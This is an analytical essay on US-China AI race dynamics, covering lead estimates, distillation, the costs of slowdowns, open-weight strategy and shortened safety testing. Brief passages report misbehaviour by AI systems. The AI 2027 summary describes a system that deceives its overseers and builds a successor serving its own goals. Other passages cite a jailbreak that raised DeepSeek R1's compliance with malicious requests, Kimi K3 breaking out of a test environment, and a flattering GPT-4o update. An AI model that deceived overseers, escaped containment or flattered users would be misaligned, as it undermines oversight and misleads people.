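Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which people play the leaders of states and AI companies. It allows for much that the formal models leave out, such as spying, elections, negotiation and lies. Each turn, four teams, usually two states and two companies, choose policies and divide their research effort before learning what the others chose. They can keep either choice secret afterwards. A facilitator decides the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with eight to twelve players.

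The companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Players stole model weights or research secrets in a great many games. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing side in a race often turned to military force. Players generally cooperated only when a government forced them to, for example by nationalising a company, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

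These are the facilitators' impressions, not measurements. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they do not say in how many games each pattern occurred. They designed the game partly to make people aware of the dangers of advanced AI, and many of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

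A game like this could easily produce a race because its designers expected one, so it is better evidence about the details of a race than about whether one would happen. Players who knew the field and had every opportunity to negotiate found it hard to trust the agreements they made. What companies told governments also differed from what they did, which a model with a single, visible level of safety cannot represent.

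### One prize, one finish, and safety that costs speed

In the Armstrong model only the winner gets a prize, but a real company in second or third place may still have millions of customers. The model can allow for this with a lower e, since a company that would prosper behind the leader minds losing less. A leader with D = 0.3 can be completely safe once e falls to 0.3. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI, would also work by lowering e. How much a race reduces safety therefore depends heavily on what the competitors think second place is worth. If Bessent is right that there is no day after tomorrow for the loser, then e is 1, and even a leader's level of safety can be no higher than D, the size of its lead.

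The income developers earn during the race has a less certain effect on safety. In Han and colleagues' model of long races, it makes developers careful because they have something to lose at every step. But the model doesn't let them spend that income on going faster, as real companies do when they use this year's revenue to help pay for next year's computing power. A company might then rush every release for fear of having less to spend on the next one.

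Assuming a single finish line is also a simplification. There is no agreed test for AGI, so competitors might disagree about whether anyone had won. If the lead can change with each new AI model, the same competitors face each other repeatedly and can respond to each other's caution with caution, which is how cooperation survives in many repeated games. Such cooperation needs the volunteers' tendency to copy a rival's last move, but that tendency also spreads recklessness once one competitor acts recklessly.

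Repeated releases also let competitors learn from failures that are not fatal. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, because the prize for going first would stay the same. A disaster could still lower the players' estimate of how likely AGI is to work safely, which would weaken the case for deploying first, but only slightly. With the numbers used above, a player would stop wanting to go first only if it thought the chance of a safe success was below one in ten.

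The models also assume that more safety always means less speed. Every precaution in the Armstrong model lowers the score, and the only way to make a system safer in Tan's model is to spend more time on research before deploying it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected that systems need some kinds of safety to be effective at all. One example is training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which researchers developed partly to make AI systems do what people want. It also made the systems much easier to sell, so companies have good commercial reasons to do this kind of work whether or not they are in a race.

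This objection limits where the models apply but does not refute them. They still apply to precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as another month of tests on a finished system, or a decision not to train a system at all. A developer with a three-week lead could lose it by testing for another month, while a developer a year ahead would lose very little.

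## How large the lead is, and how much of it could be spent on caution

Most of the recent estimates put the best American models between four and nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though a few put the gap much smaller. Nearly all the estimates rest on tests of released models, which are not always the best a company has.

The length of a lead is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability, which nobody can know in advance. Researchers usually measure how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calls the first the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap. They are equal if both sides progress at the same speed, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the leader progresses faster.

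The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. On an index of general capability, scaling01 placed it between two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. But Anthropic had already given a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners in April. Extending the trends, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after partners received it, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months depends only on the American models closest to Kimi K3, so it would have been the same if Mythos Preview had been twice as good.

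### Leads in chips, adoption and military use

A country can lead by a few months in models and by much more in computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but that the United States would still have far more chips, and more advanced ones. The prediction about models was wrong, at least on the research institute Epoch AI's index, where no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 by the end of the year. The advantage in chips remains, but its size depends on what one counts. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States controls 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent, about five to one. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The newsletter ChinaTalk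 says the leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These figures can all be true because China has bought, smuggled and rented much more computing power than it makes.

A lead in adoption is separate from a lead in capability. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) treats model capability as the most important front in the competition, but also includes domestic adoption, worldwide sales and political stability during the economic changes that AI brings. China could make up for weaker models by adopting them sooner. Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy some new capabilities within weeks. An army that needs two years to buy a system and train people on it would gain little from having the model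 seven months early.

Some of China's supposed leads are in resources that do not limit progress at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that China's industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. She also doubts that talent is returning to China. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

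### The gap between models

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and adjusts for how hard each one is. For each day, Epoch measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores less than a point apart as ties. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In a later analysis, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is also a rough guide to the national gap.

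The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's figures cover only cyber tasks, and the gap may be wider in scientific research.

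The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Live in the Future's *DeepSeek Says It's 2 Months Behind GPT-5. NIST Says 8* reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to them beforehand. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

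Developers choose which results to publish, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 found that two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none covered cyber skills, biology or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model when Epoch tested it on hard mathematics problems.

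Independent indexes differ too. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That index gave a lot of weight to short programming and agent tasks, which developers can train for fairly directly. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, research tasks, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth to twelfth place, as the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). It scored 47, compared with 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they show a gap that the older ones missed.

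Stanford University's 2026 AI Index took the opposite view. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, it said the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But a small percentage gap can take months to close. On Epoch's scale, scaling01's score for Kimi K3 is less than 3 per cent below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet Kimi K3 was still about five months behind the American frontier.

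Dating models by their public release probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any outside partner and three and a half months before the company released Fable 5, a public model of similar strength. Chinese companies seem to release their models sooner after training. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would raise Epoch's figure from seven months to nine. The adjustment is one writer's estimate, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

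### The case for breathing room

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants a slowdown so that safety work can catch up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people seriously or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had nothing relevant to study. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers use it well.

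In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. This assumes that the Chinese projects would continue at the same speed whatever the Americans did.

Amodei's argument also depends on the claim that it would be bad for China to get ahead. Anthropic's policy paper gives two main reasons to think so. First, surveillance and repression have always required large numbers of people, and powerful AI could free the Chinese Communist Party from that limit. Second, Chinese developers appear to take fewer precautions: only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations by 2025. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and discourage governments from regulating them. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues,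 in which a leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is.

Amodei concludes from all this that the lead should be as large as possible. Anthropic believes that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is ambitious, since in March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, as Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.*

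On these premises, a seven-month lead gives the leader at most seven extra months, less than Amodei says safety work needs. A lead of one to two years would provide the time he asks for. It is therefore consistent to want both a slowdown and a larger lead, even if this looks hypocritical from Beijing.

Nobody Qian asked could say how large a lead would be sufficient, so people who want a larger one can always put off slowing down until it has grown further. If safety needs one to two extra years, a figure one could take from Amodei's essay, then a lead of that length plus some margin is enough. Widening it further is a separate goal that needs its own justification.

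Some ways of widening a lead are more dangerous than others. Chip controls slow the follower. Qian notes that people also want to advance American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodei gives this process as his first reason for slowing down, and says developers should pursue it very carefully, if at all. If a company automated its research to gain six months, it would also bring forward the systems it wanted that time to prepare for.

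### What followers gain from the leader

The assumption that China would continue at full speed is doubtful because Chinese developers get some of their speed from American ones. Fast-following means progressing more cheaply because someone else went first. The best-known method is distillation, but a follower can also copy proven methods, steal weights or secrets, or wait for training materials to become cheaper. For example, leading developers pay high prices for new sets of practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. ChinaTalk says the sellers often offer these sets more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

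ChinaTalk compares a follower in the AI race to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, who blocks the wind. If the leader slows down, the follower can catch up, but has to face the wind to get ahead.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has estimated that distillation makes up about six and a half months of China's lag. As ChinaTalk describes, the institute started from the 16-fold difference in computing power and used the past relation between computing power and capability to calculate that China should be about 13 months behind. It then estimated the effect of distillation from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on the outputs of its R1 model. 80,000 Hours likens the gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is the same result in other units, since the 16-fold difference is four doublings, each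 worth a little over three months, and four times as many chips is two doublings.

That leaves a gap of six and a half months, close to what Epoch observed. The agreement is encouraging, but both steps are uncertain. The months per doubling depend on how fast the cost of matching an existing capability falls, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* argues for a 60-fold fall each year. A commenter found 16- to 26-fold reasonable for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, thought the part due to better algorithms was smaller, and considered threefold too low. If a follower's computing power stayed the same, it would need about eight months to make up a 16-fold disadvantage at the 60-fold rate, a year at 16-fold, and two and a half years at threefold.

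Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the thin evidence on distillation. When DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on the outputs of its larger model, R1, the smaller model scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition, against R1's 80. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29 per cent. Distillation seems to cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold for a broad range of skills, and by much more for a narrow one. Epoch doubts that it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would also make progress in that time.

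Followers can also copy a leader's ideas without distilling its models. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. But leaders also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their methods and weights, so copying narrows the gap less than it would if only followers did it.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, and describes the effect of the distillation campaigns Anthropic has disclosed as very mixed. Developers often use another company's model for dull work such as cleaning up data, which several models can do. But the volume has grown. In February 2026, Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies, and it later reported 151 million by Alibaba alone over three months. The largest campaigns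 concentrated on programming, where ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States.

American companies have since made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the defences. Some already exist. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A coding model's actions also stay visible, because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer.

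If the defences work and fast-following matters, the American lead should grow. The ranking Qi Ruifeng describes fits that, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests just beforehand, so it is unclear how much of China's fall came from the change. A few more months of scores with the tests unchanged would be better evidence.

### What a slowdown would cost

How long a leader can slow down before losing its lead depends heavily on what the follower does. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the leader is seven months ahead and slows to half its normal speed, while the follower continues at the leader's normal speed. The gap shrinks by half a month each month, so the follower catches up after 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months.

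During those 14 months the leader makes as much progress as it normally would in seven, so it gains seven months for safety work, the same as its original lead. The gain is the same however much the leader slows down, as long as the follower does not slow down too. If the leader stopped completely, it would still gain seven months, but the follower would catch up after seven months instead of 14.

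Suppose the follower slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy. The gap then shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, so catching up takes 7 ÷ 0.25 = 28 months. The leader gains 14 months for safety work, which falls within Amodei's year or two without a larger lead. If the follower also slowed to half speed, it would never catch up.

The result is equally sensitive to the size of the lead. With the leader at half speed, the follower needs this long to catch up:

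| Lead at the start | Follower at full speed | Follower at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Most safety rules would slow a developer by far less than half. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that means a leader moves 2 per cent more slowly, the leader would take about 29 years to lose a seven-month lead.

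The three-quarters figure is the least well supported in the example. The Institute for Progress estimated how far distillation has advanced Chinese models, not how fast they would improve if American models improved more slowly. A follower could keep improving for some time using data it had already copied. It would probably slow down most when it had almost caught up and had little left to copy.

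More chips would also help a follower. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it. They instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just within the export rules. Such purchases could let a follower continue at full speed while the leader slowed down. A follower that stole the leader's model weights would close the gap at once.

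The example also assumes that normal speed is constant. If AI systems take over more of the research, a month in 2027 could bring as much progress as several months in 2026. A leader that limited automation while its follower did not might then lose its lead much sooner than in the table. But if the follower has too few chips to run many AI researchers, the leader could slow down a lot and still stay ahead.

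Finally, a leader that spends its whole lead ends up in a level race, the most dangerous kind in the Armstrong model, with more powerful systems than before. A cautious leader would keep some of its lead, perhaps three months out of seven. It could then run at half speed for eight months against a follower at full speed, or for 16 months against a follower at three-quarters speed.

### Limiting compute, limiting automation and delaying release

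A government could slow development by limiting the computing power that companies use for training and research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, if American companies gave up half their computing power, they would still have eight times as much as Chinese companies, an advantage worth a little under ten months. If distillation still halved that advantage, the lead would fall from six and a half months to about five. If it still removed six and a half months, the lead would fall to a little over three.

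Limits on automated research would address Amodei's main fear more directly, but might shrink the lead more. Epoch expects companies with more chips to gain more from automation, since they can run more copies of the best models as researchers. That could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Qi Ruifeng suspects this has started to happen, and that it may explain why American models are pulling ahead again. If only American companies obeyed a ban, it would deprive them of an advantage their followers find hard to copy.

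If developers delay release instead, they keep building at the same speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months by copying released American models, and American developers delay each release by another six. The Chinese developers then have six months' less progress to copy, so the gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, might hardly change. ChinaTalk suggests it might even widen. A published ranking would at first show the gap narrowing, because it would leave out the newest American models.

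Longer testing before release protects the public from a model that criminals could misuse. It protects much less against a model that might escape its developer's control, since the developer is already running that model. If the danger comes from growing capability, as Amodei believes, most of it remains even when release is delayed. Delays could still usefully supplement limits on compute, because they leave followers with less to copy while the leader slows down.

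### Two endings of a story

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast with two endings. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that does most of the company's research. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them and pursuing its own goals, but they have no proof. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

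In one ending they keep using Agent-4, with some quick fixes, because they fear losing the lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government and the economy, and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other ending they restrict Agent-4, find proof that it has been lying, and shut it down. They go back to an older model and build new ones whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence does what its makers want, and a handful of people end up with enormous power over everyone else.

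By the arithmetic above, a two-month lead would last only four months at half speed against a rival at full speed. In the scenario, the slowdown succeeds partly because the American government transfers other companies' computing power to OpenBrain. This lead in chips gives the company time to be more careful without falling far behind. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up essay from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, predicts that Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up during the critical period of 2027 and 2028.

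The slowdown also succeeds because AI 2027 assumes that a few months are enough to make the new models safe. In a third ending, the committee could slow down, the safety research could take three years, and the Chinese company could overtake OpenBrain with a system as bad as Agent-4. How much caution a lead allows depends on how long the safety work takes, and nobody has measured that any better than the gap with China. OpenBrain has the same lead in both endings, but the committee uses it for caution in only one of them.

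## Why competitors release early

A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research but can't sell it, and it needs sales to help pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Even without American export controls, the Chinese companies could afford far fewer chips.

A release also attracts users, who produce data. About a million people signed up for ChatGPT in the five days after OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI learned from their conversations what people wanted from a chatbot and where ChatGPT failed. OpenAI trains on conversations with consumers who haven't opted out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025. Both usually leave business customers' data out of training, so they gain less training data than their number of users suggests.

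Investors can judge a released model by its sales and test scores. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong. Researchers are said to prefer companies whose models people use, but the evidence is mostly statements by researchers and their employers.

Customers who have built a model into their systems have reasons to stay with its supplier. They have adjusted their instructions to the model, trained their staff and completed security checks. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11 per cent of companies had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A developer that releases late may therefore wait years to win a customer.

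OpenAI has long argued that releasing models early and often is also safer, since people get used to AI gradually and failures appear while the models are still weak. This is a fair argument for releasing a weak model early, but it's less convincing for a model strong enough to do serious damage the first time it fails, or for open weights, which the developer can't recall.

### Seven weeks at the top

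OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Half of those models led for about seven weeks or less. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, for 98 days.

When a developer's lead is short, delaying a release uses up much of it. If a developer expects its new model to lead for seven weeks but delays release by four weeks for more testing, and rivals keep to their own dates, it loses more than half of that lead. Four weeks would have been 8 per cent of GPT-4's lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release. A developer that waited as long in 2026 could expect several rival models to appear in the meantime.

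The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, based on Epoch's count, but Epoch counts models rather than companies and treats any rise in the top score as a new leader. For example, GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. On Epoch's published scores, OpenAI led from June to November 2025, Google for the next 23 days, and OpenAI again from December until at least June 2026. Companies therefore hold the lead for much longer than seven weeks.

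Losing first place does a developer less harm if few customers switch, because it then loses mainly new customers who choose a supplier while a rival is ahead.

An AI company's nearest rival is usually in the same country. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, while American companies often trail each other by weeks. An American company that delays a release to test for another month therefore mostly risks losing business to another American company. A rule requiring all American companies to test for the extra month would remove most of that risk and give Chinese developers at most a month to catch up.

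### Why followers give their models away

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of the income from selling access to it. In an invented example, a model costs $1 to run for every million tokens and its developer charges $5. Once the weights are public, another company can run the same model and charge $1.20. A leader has a lot to lose because it can charge $5 while customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. A follower with a weaker model couldn't have charged that much, so it loses less by releasing the weights.

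In return, the follower gets users. By March 2026, according to Luong, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Some of that work benefits the original developers or nearby companies. For example, several of the small models DeepSeek distilled from R1 were versions of Qwen, so DeepSeek improved Alibaba's product at no cost to Alibaba.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that being open helps a company attract engineers, who take pride in having others build on their work. He added that keeping a model closed would protect a developer only temporarily.

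Open models also push down the leader's prices. In January 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. Luong puts Kimi's price at $1.20 per million tokens, against $4.81 for GPT-5.2. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That August, OpenAI published the weights of two models but kept its best ones closed.

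Open weights can win political allies too. ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translation from a satirical Chinese blog, says that the US government considered restricting American companies' use of open models after Moonshot released Kimi K3. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open models, and the government did not ban K3. The blogger doubts that so many would have defended a closed Chinese model. That seems right, since many signatories sell chips or computing services to people who run open models.

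Meta, an American company, has also used this strategy. It published the weights of its Llama models while it trailed OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. But Epoch lists Meta's 2026 flagship model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service.

### Signs that Chinese developers are closing their best models

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from 2025, and Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, as closed too, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the launch as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba promised to release smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. These can still attract outside programmers while Alibaba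 charges for the large model.

Moonshot did the opposite less than two weeks earlier. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its best model, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that companies must negotiate a separate agreement if they resell the model and take in more than $20 million a year. Moonshot thus tries to keep some of the income that companies usually give up when they publish a model's weights.

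The risk of misuse may be part of the reason for closing a model. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who say hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and requiring licences to export the core technology of the most advanced models.

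ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft rules would require a licence for any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No Chinese model had reached the calculation threshold by then, but four had passed the parameter threshold. The rules would not apply to technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

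Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 19 days after the draft appeared. There's no evidence that Moonshot released it sooner because of the draft. The rules wouldn't necessarily end open releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the ministry plans simpler procedures for open models, such as automatic licences. So far, one large company has kept its best model closed, as it had sometimes done before, while Moonshot, a start-up, has released its best model openly.

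### What governments gain from a release

A government can hope to export a whole technology stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that work together. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of the American stack. A country that buys the whole stack will find it expensive to change supplier.

Chinese models have spread even to countries that want to depend less on China. Japan's government helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten launched in March 2026 as the country's largest model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* says the model's configuration files showed that it was a version of DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is a version of Qwen. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026,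 giving China an institution through which it can offer such models.

Open-weight models make customers less dependent on their supplier than closed models do. Washington can order an American company to stop serving a foreign customer, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Beijing can't disable a copy of DeepSeek on a Japanese computer. It could withhold the next version, and the proposed licences would give it a legal way to do so. That would soon affect customers who need the newest model, though it might never matter to a hospital satisfied with last year's.

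Prestige is harder to measure. After R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, the largest such fall for any company in stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours. Four weeks after releasing R1, Liang attended a meeting between Xi and China's best-known business leaders. However, governments do not always want early releases. The American order against Fable 5 and the Chinese draft rules both prioritize control of a powerful model over its sales.

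### Whether competition has shortened safety testing

The best-documented case is Google's response to ChatGPT. Google had shown a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely. In December 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google risked more damage to its reputation than a start-up did and had to be more careful. A month later, The New York Times reported that an internal presentation proposed a "green lane" to speed up safety reviews and said Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

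Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented an AI version of its Bing search engine. Google opened Bard to the public in March. According to Bloomberg, employees who tested Bard had called it a pathological liar, and the head of Google's AI review team overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google's own documents link faster reviews to a rival's release.

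The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from people who worked on its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, after previously allowing months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper attributed the shorter testing periods to competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

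OpenAI's reply may be partly right, because a computer can run tests in a day that once took people weeks. But days of automated testing do not replace months of people trying things nobody had planned. The independent organisation METR also said that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time before the model's release that month.

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of the conference and gave the safety team nine days to assess the model. OpenAI has denied cutting corners on safety. In January 2025, Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 by publicly promising that "we will pull up some releases". This is direct evidence that a competitor changed OpenAI's release dates, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI shortened any tests.

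The documents and testimony make it very likely that competition has shortened some tests. Nobody has shown that this happened throughout the industry, or that a longer test would have prevented a particular disaster. Developers can also delay releases for reasons other than caution. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed releases because it was short of chips.

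### Published safety tests in China and the United States

Anthropic says that by 2025 none of China's 13 top developers had disclosed testing whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a test by the US government's CAISI, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous questions about weapons far less often than American frontier models did. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them, so it has an interest in the comparison, but other organisations did the tests.

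The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared seven developers in July 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities. The American companies Meta and xAI had not, nor had the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The institute added Alibaba when it repeated the comparison that December, and gave Alibaba and those four companies grades in the D range.

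A developer may also test a model without publishing the results. Chinese law requires developers to assess a chatbot's security and register it before offering it to the public. The assessments cover political content as well as other harms. Developers report them to the regulator, but outsiders rarely see the results. DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 in Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights.

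These comparisons cannot show that competition causes the differences, because the two countries also differ in law, money and disclosure practices. Publishing test results also does not guarantee that a model is safe. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute but did not attack other companies' websites. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish far more, did attack outside websites that summer.

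### What pushes the other way

Liability has led some companies to change their products after people were hurt. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and that November the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death.

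Lawsuits work best when a court can connect a particular product to a particular victim. They are much less effective at deterring catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a disaster that costs ten times its value is no worse for its shareholders than one that costs exactly its value. Damages also come too late if the harm is irreversible. Bessent's view that liability is the best guarantee of safety is therefore more plausible for chatbots than for the dangers that worry Amodei.

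Customers reward reliability when they would suffer without it. A bank won't buy a model that invents account balances. But the victims of a cyberattack usually aren't customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, and DeepSeek's models remained popular despite CAISI's results. Users may even prefer a worse model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later admitted that it had released the update because users in trials liked it, even though some expert testers had felt something was off.

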